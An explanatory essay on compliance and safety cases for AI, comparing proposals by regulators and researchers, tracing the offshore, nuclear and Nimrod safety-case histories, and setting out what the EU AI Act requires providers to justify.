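# Compliance cases for AI: documentation that argues, with evidence, that a provider has met its duties

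## What is a compliance case, and who has proposed one for AI?

A compliance case is a document in which the provider of an AI system, meaning the company that develops the system and places it on the market, argues with evidence that it has met a legal or policy duty. The provider writes it for review by a regulator, an auditor, a customer or sometimes the company's own board. It is based on the safety case, a written argument that an installation or a product is safe enough, which regulators of nuclear power, petrochemical plants and railways already require before they grant a licence. Several groups of researchers and one regulator have proposed adopting the practice for AI.

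### One duty, three kinds of record

The EU's AI Act classes some systems as "high-risk", including software for screening job applicants. Under *Article 9*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, the provider of such a system must manage its risks until the overall residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards are in place) "is judged to be acceptable". This duty is awkward to document because the clause sets no numerical threshold and does not specify who makes the judgment.

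Suppose a company sells applicant-screening software and wants to show that it has met this duty. One risk is that the software passes over qualified women more often than equally qualified men. The company could keep a checklist with a row for "residual risk assessed and judged acceptable", marked with a tick, a date and somebody's initials. A good checklist helps an assessor know what to look at. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, for example, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) broke the Act's broad requirements into smaller ones and matched each to a concrete verification activity. But a tick records only that somebody judged the risk acceptable, not their grounds for doing so.

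Alternatively, the company could describe the system. Developers already do this in model cards, which are short standard sheets on a model's intended use, performance and limits, and the Act requires a technical file. Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025), in *TechOps*, offer templates for such files, one each for data, models and applications, and tried the application template on a system that monitors construction sites for hazards. For the screening software, the file might record a test on 5,000 men and 5,000 women with matching qualifications, in which the software shortlisted 20% of the men and 18% of the women (invented figures). A reader would learn a good deal about the software but would still have to work out alone whether a gap of two percentage points is acceptable.

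The company could instead present an argument that starts with its conclusion, that the residual risk is acceptable, and then gives its reasons. It would explain why it set a limit of three percentage points, and state that the measured gap is two points, that the test applicants resemble real applicants, and that staff will repeat the measurement every quarter and withdraw the software if the gap grows. A reviewer could then object, for instance, that with samples of that size the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.5 to 3.5 points, so the test does not rule out a gap above the company's own limit. The technical file contained the same figures, but it did not state a limit or an inference that a reviewer could challenge.

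In safety engineering, the *claim* is what the provider asserts, here that the gap is within the limit. The *evidence* is the test results, records and analyses that support the claim, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a *safety case* as one that uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The paper explicitly excludes collections of relevant information and checklists of best practices, because neither explains why the information is sufficient. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until the arguments show otherwise.

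*Assurance case* is the general term for a structured argument that a system has some stated property, usually safety, though it could be security or fairness. In a compliance case, the claim is that the provider has met a particular duty.

In practice a provider would keep all three records, and would use the argument to explain which claims the technical file and the completed checklist support.

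### Why a reviewer would want the argument

A provider needs to argue that it has complied when a rule sets a goal but leaves the method open. Some duties need no such argument. If the law requires a provider to register a system in a database, for example, an official can check the database.

*The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Bishop, Penny and colleagues, 2001) illustrates the difference with rules about a cliff. A rule can order the owner to put a one-metre rail along the edge, or to prevent people from falling off. An inspector can check the rail with a tape measure. Under the second rule, the owner might plant a thick hedge or move the footpath, and the inspector can judge compliance only by judging the owner's reasons for thinking the chosen measure will work. The paper came from staff of the UK's Civil Aviation Authority and the safety consultancy Adelard, who were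 working on rules for air traffic software. They concluded that producing a safe system is not enough in their field, because the regulator also needs explicit evidence that the risks are tolerable.

They had two main complaints about rules like the one-metre-rail requirement. First, a company that carries out the prescribed steps has met its legal responsibility, so if an accident still happens, the fault seems to lie with whoever wrote the rule. Second, such rules record the best practice of their time. They go out of date when the technology changes, and may eventually stop companies from adopting something better.

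Both complaints apply to AI with some force. Buhl and colleagues examined the conditions under which a regulator should prefer safety cases to specific rules, and thought most of them probably hold for the most capable AI systems. Experts have little confidence about which measures reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Developers know far more about their systems than regulators do, and there are few enough developers that regulators can review each one.

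Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge the drawbacks of using cases. Specific rules are usually public and short, a regulator can apply them consistently, and a company can find out in advance whether it complies. A case, by contrast, may be long, technical and partly secret. Its acceptance depends on a regulator's judgement, so a bad one may get through, and the regulator may come to rely on the industry to explain what good practice is. Buhl and colleagues conclude that neither approach is better in the abstract. For the AI Act, this seems to mean that a provider should argue only where the Act uses words like "acceptable" and use a plain list for the rest.

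### Is "compliance case" an established term?

No. It is a convenient label, and people who work on assurance mostly use other words for the same thing.

Risknowlogy uses the phrase *Compliance Case* as the name of a module in a commercial software product. The module combines predefined checklists with assigned roles and structured document reviews. It is a tool for managing the first kind of record above, with evidence attached, so a buyer who expected a reasoned argument might be surprised.

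Researchers who do mean a reasoned argument tend to write "assurance case" and then name the law. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025) describes a method for generating assurance cases from the requirements of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and then automatically checking whether the evidence supports the claims. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) uses the same term for the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026) uses a third label. It describes a software design in which a language model drafts the argument and fixed rules then check that every claim has evidence with a recorded origin. Software engineers also speak of a "conformance argument", which first splits the main claim by the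 requirements of a standard, whereas a typical safety argument splits it by hazard.

Guidance from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) supports this usage, because it is intended to apply to any property that needs assurance, even though the club's focus is safety. A compliance case can therefore reasonably be seen as an assurance case about a duty, and "assurance case" is the term to search for when looking for earlier work.

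### Four proposals

This section compares four proposals for AI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes assurance cases in *Annexe 5* of its guidance on explaining AI decisions. *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) sets out at book length a framework that researchers at the Alan Turing Institute submitted to the Council of Europe in September 2021. Buhl and colleagues, writing from the Centre for the Governance of AI, deal with the most capable general-purpose systems. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) covers industrial machines ("homologation" is the official approval of a product before sale).

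| Proposal | Who writes the case | Property to establish | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | The designers and developers of the AI system, including outside vendors | Fairness, responsibility, safety and performance, beneficial impact | People subject to a decision, who get a summary; buyers, independent assessors and auditors |
| Leslie and colleagues | The project team | Safety, accountability, fairness, explainability, and the quality and protection of data | Rights-holders, buyers, regulators, policymakers |
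| Buhl and colleagues | The developer | No unacceptable risk of catastrophe in a given deployment | An internal or outside reviewer, then the board or a regulator |
| Locherer and colleagues | The manufacturer | Tolerable risk from an AI safety component, as EU law requires | A notified body, the outside organisation that assesses the product |

The first two are closely related, since the ICO wrote its guidance with the Turing Institute, so they should not count as independent support for the idea. Both use the case mainly to explain how a team worked. The ICO contrasts this with an older style of governance that was often a check-box exercise after the fact, and says the work begins with the project's goals and continues through monitoring once the system is in use. One of its sample claims, that the model's target variable does not reflect structural bias, would fit the screening software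 well. The target variable is what the model learns to predict, and if that is "people whom past managers promoted", it may reflect those managers' bias. To back the claim, the team would explain how it kept such bias out of the target and point to documents recording that work. A rejected applicant could read a plain summary while an auditor reads the full version, and the company can keep commercially sensitive evidence in a repository with restricted access. All this is advice about a reasonable method, and the ICO is reviewing the guidance after a change in the law, so it may change.

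Leslie and colleagues' framework comes nearest to a compliance case in purpose, because they designed it to help AI projects comply with a binding legal instrument that the Council of Europe was then preparing. The framework allows claims about the system ("the model is robust") and about the project ("we consulted the people affected"). Claims about the project matter a great deal when a case has to prove a provider's conduct. In one example, independent experts review a developer's training data and agree that the data are accurate, representative and up to date. The developer may well be confident after this review, but assurance, as Leslie and colleagues use the term, begins only when the developer can justify that confidence to somebody else.

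Another of their examples shows what an argument adds to a checklist. A team claims that stakeholders approved a design choice and cites its report on the consultation. But the team had mailed people the plans, given them a week to object, and counted silence as approval. A reviewer using a checklist would tick "stakeholders consulted". A reviewer who can trace the claim to the evidence and ask how the evidence supports it has a fair chance of noticing the problem.

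Buhl and colleagues narrow the property and raise the stakes. Their illustrative case is for a chatbot-like model that anyone with a free account can use, and its objective has a number in it: the developer must show that the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. The argument they sketch is that the model is not capable enough to do such harm even if it tried, with evaluations of dangerous capabilities as the evidence. It also has an expiry condition. The developer allows a margin for improvements after release, such as a year's expected progress in prompting and tooling, and has to write a new case when the margin is used up. They say clearly that the sketch only shows the form, and that they do not claim such a case would be sound. (It is hard to see how capability tests alone could support a figure like one in ten million.)

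If a law required developers to manage the risks but let them choose the methods, a regulator could use the safety case to decide whether they had done enough to comply. After an accident, a regulator might return to the same document to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

Locherer and colleagues write for the most specific reader, a notified body that has to decide whether a particular component, such as a camera system that detects people near a machine, meets the EU's Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. Traditionally, the notified body might run a fixed set of tests, such as whether a sensor detects a black cylinder. A learning system could memorise those tests, so passing them would show very little. The assessor therefore needs to understand why the manufacturer believes the component will work outside the test hall. Locherer and colleagues want claims precise enough to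 measure, each with a monitor that keeps running after the sale. For example, if the camera misses a person in five successive frames, the corresponding claim no longer holds and the manufacturer has to find out why.

They acknowledge that neither regulation mentions assurance arguments, but argue that preparing one would also fill the technical file and support the risk and quality management that the law does require. This is plausible, but they support it by comparing lists of requirements, without taking a real component through an assessment, and they expect smaller companies to struggle with the cost. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended both regulations and narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that it no longer covers a system whose only job is convenience or efficiency. Anyone using the paper as a guide to the law would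 need to check it against the amended text.

### Safe, or compliant?

"The system is safe" and "the provider met its duty" are different conclusions, and either can be true without the other.

A system can comply with the Act and still harm people's rights. Suppose the screening company did everything the Act requires. It tested for the biases it could reasonably foresee, justified its limits and kept its records. A year later, a popular translation tool changes how it phrases CVs, and the screening software starts marking down applicants who write in a second language. *Article 82* of the Act covers such cases. If a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to remove the risk.

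Suppose the software is fair, but the company never registered it in the EU database and cannot produce the technical documentation. Article 83 treats these failures as formal non-compliance, and the authority can order the company to fix them without first finding that the software is dangerous.

The two conclusions do overlap where the duty itself concerns risk. To show that residual risk is acceptable under Article 9, the screening company has to make what is in effect a safety argument, and that argument will be the hardest part of its compliance case. Even so, Article 82 evidently covers systems that comply with the Act, including Article 9, and still turn out to be dangerous, which can happen because a provider can judge the available evidence carefully and be wrong.

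Getting from compliance to safety therefore requires the further premise that the rule is good enough. Buhl and colleagues make this point about the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will then apply. A developer can show that it followed its framework fully, but for a safety case it would also have to justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model just under a capability threshold is safe to release. *Pitfall* (2019), a post on a blog about autonomous vehicle safety, similarly warns that a technical standard helps only if it suits the domain, scope and level of integrity that the product needs. According to the post, some car makers used to rely on their own software guidelines. Experts have at least debated a public standard openly, whereas a company that wrote its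 own rules has to supply the evidence that they are good enough.

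## What happened when other industries required a written safety case?

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and a series of oil and gas fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a production platform in the North Sea, and 167 men died. According to *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, burning oil spread to the deck below and after 20 minutes burned through a pipe carrying gas between Piper Alpha and a neighbouring platform. Gas from the pipe fed a huge jet of flame. Most of the men were in the accommodation block, and smoke cut them off from the lifeboats. Most of the 62 survivors escaped by climbing down knotted ropes or jumping.

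### From "fit this valve" to "show that you control the risk"

A week later the government set up a public inquiry under Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge. The energy secretary published its report on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen found many problems with how the company ran the platform, according to a report in Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead* on a speech he gave 25 years after the fire. There was no procedure for shift handovers. The permit-to-work system, which required staff to get written permission before starting a hazardous job, was inadequate, and people often ignored it.

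Rules that require specific equipment, such as a valve, don't prevent failures in how people manage that equipment. An oil platform's operator can install every valve the law requires and still lose track of which ones a maintenance crew has removed. This probably happened on Piper Alpha, where the night shift started a pump whose safety valve the day shift had removed.

British law had already begun to move away from such rules on land. The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, recounts this change in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. Before 1974, workplace safety law was a patchwork of rules, each prescribing a fixed solution in response to a past accident in a particular industry. The government did not have the staff to keep them all up to date. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 instead set goals and left employers to work out how to meet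 them. It did not require safety cases, but high-risk industries increasingly used them to show that they had complied.

Cullen made the safety case compulsory offshore. Barrell (1992) recounts that the government immediately accepted all 106 recommendations in his report, including a single safety regulator for the industry. Enforcement moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and the first offshore safety case regulations followed in 1992. Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster* reports that HSE had accepted a case for every installation in UK waters by November 1995.

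Cullen did not want to abolish fixed rules. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* points out that Cullen recommended both kinds of rule and that Britain adopted both. The review replies to Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who argues that writing a case for safety leads people to look for evidence that confirms it. The offshore regime therefore requires a safety case in addition to specific requirements.

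The rules now in force are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. Under these rules, HSE and the Secretary of State act together as the authority. The company that operates a production platform must write the case and send it to the authority at least six months before it starts work, unless the authority allows less time. The company may not operate the platform until the authority has accepted the case.

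In the safety case, the operator has to demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely each one is and how bad it would be, and taken suitable measures against it. The operator also has to demonstrate that its management system is adequate to ensure that it obeys the relevant safety law. This second part of the safety case is effectively a compliance case.

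Several other provisions make it harder to treat the document as a formality. The operator must tell the authority about a new platform's design early enough to act on the authority's comments. It must also list the parts of the installation that are critical to safety, have an outside verifier examine them, and record any reservations the verifier has about the list. According to the explanatory note to the regulations, operators must also review the case every five years and follow the procedures it describes. A company that promises weekly inspections in its case is therefore legally required to carry them out.

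### Nuclear sites and tower blocks

The nuclear industry was the first to face this requirement. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the British practice to 1965, after a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957. A 1965 Act set up a licensing regime in which the operator has to produce safety cases at every phase of a plant's life. Much as in the offshore industry, the operator writes the case and a specialist regulator decides whether the work may go ahead.

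Housing is the latest industry required to produce safety cases. In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The Building Safety Act 2022 requires whoever is responsible for an occupied high-rise block to prepare a safety case report for a regulator. Under the offshore regime, a new oil platform cannot start operating until the authority accepts its case. But thousands of towers already had residents when the housing law came in, so the regulator has to review many buildings while people live in them. Refusing a case is much more awkward once people depend on what it covers. A regulator that started to ask for cases about AI systems already on the market would face the same difficulty.

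### The Nimrod safety case

The best-documented failure of a safety case concerns XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2013) describes its loss in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*. On 2 September 2006, the aircraft was flying over Helmand Province in Afghanistan and had just refuelled in mid-air. Within 90 seconds, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from another bay. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first fire warning, the pilot of a nearby Harrier saw the Nimrod explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

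The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the fire to fuel meeting the hot-air "cross-feed" duct in a bay beside a fuel tank. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969 and later made two changes that increased the danger, the second of which was a permanent system for refuelling in the air. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling. Fuel could escape from a valve on the outside of the aircraft, run back along the fuselage and seep in through joints.

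If he was right, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and that the crew and the maintenance staff had done their jobs correctly. An inspector looking for faulty parts would have passed the aircraft. Finding the danger required someone to think about how two sound parts might interact, which is the kind of thinking a safety case is supposed to prompt.

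The Nimrod had a recent safety case. The Ministry of Defence had made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. The Nimrod's safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 to produce and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

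Haddon-Cave's executive summary traces how this process handled Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the cross-feed duct. BAE Systems did not assess H73 properly and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, many with only a vague note calling for further work. At the handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the task, and Haddon-Cave found that they deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The project team then went through the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable".

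The case was also wrong about plain facts. The Military Aviation Authority lists the main errors, which fall into a simple comparison:

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only during engine start | Crews used it routinely throughout flight, to supply extra air conditioning |
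| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Records showed 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired the Nimrods could have corrected most of this in an afternoon. But they had no part in writing the case, and very few knew it existed. Anyone who wanted to read all of it had to use a particular computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

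Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this saw the case as writing down what they already knew, and it became a tick-box exercise. He said the project team had "outsourced its thinking". The document may have done harm, since anyone who read in it that the bay had a fire suppression system had less reason to worry about a fire there.

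He also concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the crash. He judged this in hindsight, but the evidence for it is fairly strong. The leak records existed, crews had already seen fuel escape from the valve during refuelling, and a visit to an aircraft would have shown that the bay had no extinguishers.

BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, and apologised. Army Technology reported that the head of the ministry's project team told the inquest his side had made mistakes in the hazard assessment.

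### Paperwork in place of thought

Haddon-Cave thought the Nimrod case was typical of military safety cases at the time. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he revisited the dozen general faults he had listed in the review. Consultants wrote enormous documents, partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. They argued that a platform was safe without examining how it might be unsafe, so they tended to reach whatever conclusion the customer wanted. Auditors checked that people had followed the process but seldom asked whether the argument was any good.

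Anyone who plans to write a compliance case should worry about one item on Haddon-Cave's list, his complaint that safety cases were drawn up "for compliance reasons only", in the same mechanical format each time, some of them by secretaries at consulting firms. Railway regulators had already met this problem. Lord Cullen led another inquiry after the Ladbroke Grove train crash, and a former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" without checking what staff did. The witness said they tested whether the company had followed its accepted case but seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate.

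Tim Kelly, a University of York researcher who did much to develop the modern safety case, has described a related mistake, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises. A writer can work through a safety standard clause by clause and answer every one without asking whether this particular system is safe. A compliance case is especially prone to this mistake, because the law's clauses are the natural way to organise it.

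Haddon-Cave still recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when used properly, but under different rules. The armed forces and their regulator should write them in-house, with crews and mechanics playing a major part. They should be short and easy to understand, and each aircraft type should have a single one for its whole life. He also wanted to change the name to "Risk Case" and replace the definition. Instead of a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case" that a system is safe, writers would provide "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British legal standard. This change makes it easier for a writer to report that a risk is not under control.

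That December, the ministry accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations in Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009). One was to create an independent regulator, which became the Military Aviation Authority. His new name for the safety case did not last, and the Authority's manual still uses "safety case", with a definition very close to the one he wanted to replace.

Some of the old faults persisted. The Authority acknowledges that a military safety case is "all too often" a store of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. It also found in audits that people still had a poor understanding of what a robust case was for. HSE lists similar faults in the weak cases it has reviewed. They assert things without arguing for them, leave assumptions unstated and deal poorly with software.

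### Do safety cases reduce harm?

Nobody has properly measured how requiring safety cases affects accidents. Buhl and colleagues, who favour safety cases for AI, acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, citing a 2021 paper by Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at York, and others. The effect could be large, small or even negative.

The evidence that safety cases work is mostly opinion. Buhl and colleagues cite Rinehart and others (2017), who found that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. This deserves some weight, since an engineer who discovered a hazard while writing a case knows something that accident statistics do not capture. But people who write safety cases for a living are likely to think well of them, and they cannot observe the accidents that would have happened without them. Several of the people who signed off the Nimrod case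 might well have called safety cases effective in 2005. In an industry survey reported by OE Digital, 76% of respondents thought a goal-setting regime was the most effective way to improve safety, but they too had a reason to favour it, since it leaves companies free to choose their own methods.

Sujan and others (2016) reviewed how six UK industries use safety cases. A comparison like this can show how practice differs between industries and why each adopted safety cases, but measuring how many accidents they prevented would also require outcomes from similar companies that did not use them. Habli and colleagues conclude from the review that industries adopt safety cases on "face validity", meaning that they look like a sensible idea. Most adopted them just after a disaster, when the government was under pressure to act, so the six adoptions are much weaker evidence that safety cases work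 than six independent decisions based on results would be.

If offshore accidents fell after the safety case regime began, it would be hard to tell from a before-and-after comparison how much the safety case contributed, because other changes happened at the same time. Operators spent an estimated £1 billion on upgrades in the immediate aftermath of Piper Alpha, the industry got a new regulator, and Cullen's other recommendations came in alongside the safety case.

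Disasters are also too rare for counting them to settle whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry suffers a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha at random, once every 30 years on average (an invented rate). Even if its safety has not improved at all, it has an e⁻¹, or about 37%, chance of getting through a given 30 years without one. The chance of a disaster-free run at that same rate would fall below 5% only after about 90 years.

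The Nimrod inquiry traces in detail how a safety case can go through every formal step and still miss the main danger. It covers a single failure, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Inquiries also examine only failures, so nobody writes a report when a safety case leads an engineer to reroute a pipe and this prevents a crash.

The argument for safety cases therefore rests on reasoning and professional judgement, with hardly any outcome data. The same is probably true of many safety practices, but proponents of compliance cases for AI should not say that safety cases have been proven to work in other industries.

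### What the comparison with AI needs

Proposals for AI safety cases usually begin by citing their use in nuclear power and aviation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that this justification works only if AI researchers adopt those industries' methods as well as the name. They think researchers have adopted too little so far.

Their main complaint is that most published AI safety cases start once a model is finished and argue that tests found nothing dangerous in it. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, and the bird-strike test is one step among many. The equivalent for an AI model would be to start the case before training and let it influence decisions such as which training methods to use to limit what the model can do with chemical or biological weapons. Developers could make this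 change if they chose to, but the remaining conditions depend more on the nature of AI models and on who oversees them.

A safety case needs a system with a clear boundary. An offshore operator can list the critical parts of a platform, and the law requires it to. The boundary is less clear for AI. A finished model is a fixed file of numbers, but people use it together with instructions, software tools and other people's products, and Habli and colleagues argue that a case has to cover the whole arrangement. The maker of the applicant-screening software from earlier could define and justify a boundary around its product. The provider of a general-purpose model can do this for its own chatbot, less well for products that its customers build, and hardly at all once it has published the model for anyone to download and modify.

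The writer also has to know where and how people will use the system. Kelly says nobody can argue for safety without considering the context of use. Civil aviation manages without a single overall case because airlines fly in a stable, well-understood setting, so the manufacturer, the maintenance company and the airline each argue for their own part. Military aircraft do not have that stability, so the Military Aviation Authority wants one argument covering everything. Under the offshore regulations, a mobile drilling rig's case must identify the major hazards of every operation the rig can perform.

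Nobody could write that list for a general-purpose AI model. Habli and colleagues note that recent work on such models considers their capabilities apart from any particular use. Buhl and colleagues reply, in effect, that letting anyone with an account ask anything is also a setting, and that a case can specify who has access and how. Their reply is reasonable for a few catastrophic risks, where the writer can ask what a malicious user might achieve. It does not help much with ordinary harms that depend on whether the user is a nurse or a recruiter. So this condition holds for single-purpose AI systems, but only in part for general-purpose models.

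The third requirement is failure data. The Nimrod team had decades of leak records and ignored them. With good records, an engineer can estimate how often a coupling leaks and combine that with other known rates to estimate the probability of a kind of fire that has never happened. Some AI companies are building up similar records, such as self-driving car operators, which can count collisions per mile. Providers of general-purpose models can measure common failures, such as false statements, from tests and from use. But they have no record of catastrophes to count from, and a model has no parts like couplings whose separate failure rates they could combine. Data about an old model also may not apply to its successor.

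Finally, the analogy holds only if an expert regulator has the power to refuse a case. In Britain, an offshore platform cannot operate unless the authority accepts its case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod had no such regulator, and the project team that needed the case finished was also one of the bodies that approved it. Kelly adds that a regime needs people skilled at challenging arguments as well as people who can write them, and that organisations often forget the first group. For AI components in machinery, a notified body can already refuse approval. For general-purpose models, Buhl and colleagues listed the capacity to review cases among the unsolved problems in 2024, and neither EU nor UK law requires a regulator to accept a company's case before the company releases a model. A provider can have its own staff approve the case and go ahead, which is closer to the Nimrod arrangement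 than to the offshore one.

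## What do current rules already require providers to justify?

Several provisions of the EU's AI Act require a provider to give reasons, though none requires it to write a safety case. These provisions are easy to miss because far more require only facts, and the Act often puts both requirements in the same sentence.

### High-risk systems: new dates and missing standards

The Act's most detailed duties fall on providers of high-risk systems, and they do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring. Without a delay, the maker of the screening software would already have had to comply. EU legislators postponed the duties through amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Commission's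 *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate (Annex I).

In the preamble to the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of assessment frameworks in the member states. The missing standards affect how much a provider has to argue. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, one that a European standards body wrote at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the provider has to argue from the words of the Act itself.

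Under the amended Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission can also issue its own "common specifications" as a fallback. A provider that does not comply with them must "duly justify" that its own solution is at least equivalent. This is the plainest demand for an argument in the high-risk rules, but it is fairly easy to meet, since the provider only has to compare its solution with a published one rather than show from scratch that its solution is good enough.

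### What the technical file has to explain

Article 9, on risk management, requires a judgement that the residual risk is acceptable (see the first section). Two of its other clauses also implicitly require reasons.

The provider has to justify its choice of safeguards. It must eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and only then add controls for the risks that remain. It must also inform the system's users and, where appropriate, train them. Suppose the screening software marks down applicants with gaps in their employment, which affects women more than men. The company could retrain the model or warn recruiters about the problem. If it only warns them, it needs to explain why retraining was not feasible.

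The other clause requires providers to test against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The screening company must therefore set its limit of three percentage points before it runs the test, so it cannot choose a limit that the software has already met. The clause gives no reason for setting the limit at three points rather than one.

The provider then has to put this into a technical file. In the Commission's consolidated text, *Article 11* requires a file "drawn up in such a way as to demonstrate" that the system complies, with enough information for authorities to assess whether it does. *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents under nine headings, and nearly all of them are descriptions. The provider describes its software versions, the hardware, the user interface, where its data came from and how staff labelled it. The provider also includes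 test reports signed and dated by the people responsible.

The file must give reasons at only a few points. It must give the main design choices, "including the rationale and assumptions made", and the decisions about any trade-off the provider made to meet the Act's requirements. If the screening company chose a simpler, slightly less accurate model so that recruiters could see why it ranked someone low, it would explain that choice here. The file must also assess what human oversight the system needs and describe "the appropriateness of the performance metrics".

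For risk management, however, the annex requires only "a detailed description" of the provider's system. A company could fill in all nine headings without explaining why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. The word "demonstrate" in Article 11 probably requires it to give those reasons, because a file without them hardly demonstrates compliance with Article 9. Authorities will not have to decide this point until the duties apply.

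Smaller companies may get less room to explain themselves. Under the amended Article 11, they can supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission must draw up and outside assessors must accept. Whether they write an argument or fill in boxes will depend a good deal on how the Commission designs the form.

### Arguing that a system is not high-risk

A provider can avoid all these duties by concluding that its system is not high-risk. *Article 6* exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only "a narrow procedural task". Software that converts CVs into a common layout might qualify. The screening software almost certainly would not, because it scores applicants on their personal data, which is profiling, and the exemption never covers a system that profiles people.

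A provider that relies on the exemption "shall document its assessment" before it sells the system. It must also register the system and show the assessment to a national authority on request. The Article does not specify the document's form or length, or use the word "justify". But an assessment that a risk is not significant can hardly be anything but an argument, so in practice the document may be a very short compliance case.

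The argument that a system is exempt may be short, but it needs care, because a provider that gets it wrong has skipped the risk management, the technical file and all the other duties the exemption lifts. The European Commission has published draft guidelines with examples of systems that do and don't qualify, though it warns that the examples are not exhaustive. A provider can cite an example that closely resembles its product, but if the product is unusual, it has to argue from the exemption's conditions.

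### Who checks the file before sale

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the requirements. For most of the Annex III list, including hiring, credit and education, *Article 43* has the provider's own staff do the checking. Nobody outside the screening company has to read its file before the software goes on sale. The company signs a declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years and takes responsibility for its accuracy. A national authority may ask for the papers later.

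Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications in full. Otherwise they have to go to a notified body, which under *Annex VII* examines both the technical file and the provider's quality management system. The missing standards therefore lead to more outside scrutiny of biometric systems but not of hiring software, whose provider would argue from the text of the Act alone and then approve its own argument.

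AI inside a regulated product follows the procedure in the law for that product. The Omnibus clarified that a manufacturer does not have to choose an outside assessment merely because its product contains a high-risk AI safety component. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the rest of the Annex III list, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies to carry out the assessments.

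### General-purpose models

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act itself mostly requires providers to describe their models. Article 53 requires providers to document how they trained and tested the model, tell the companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless their models carry systemic risk.

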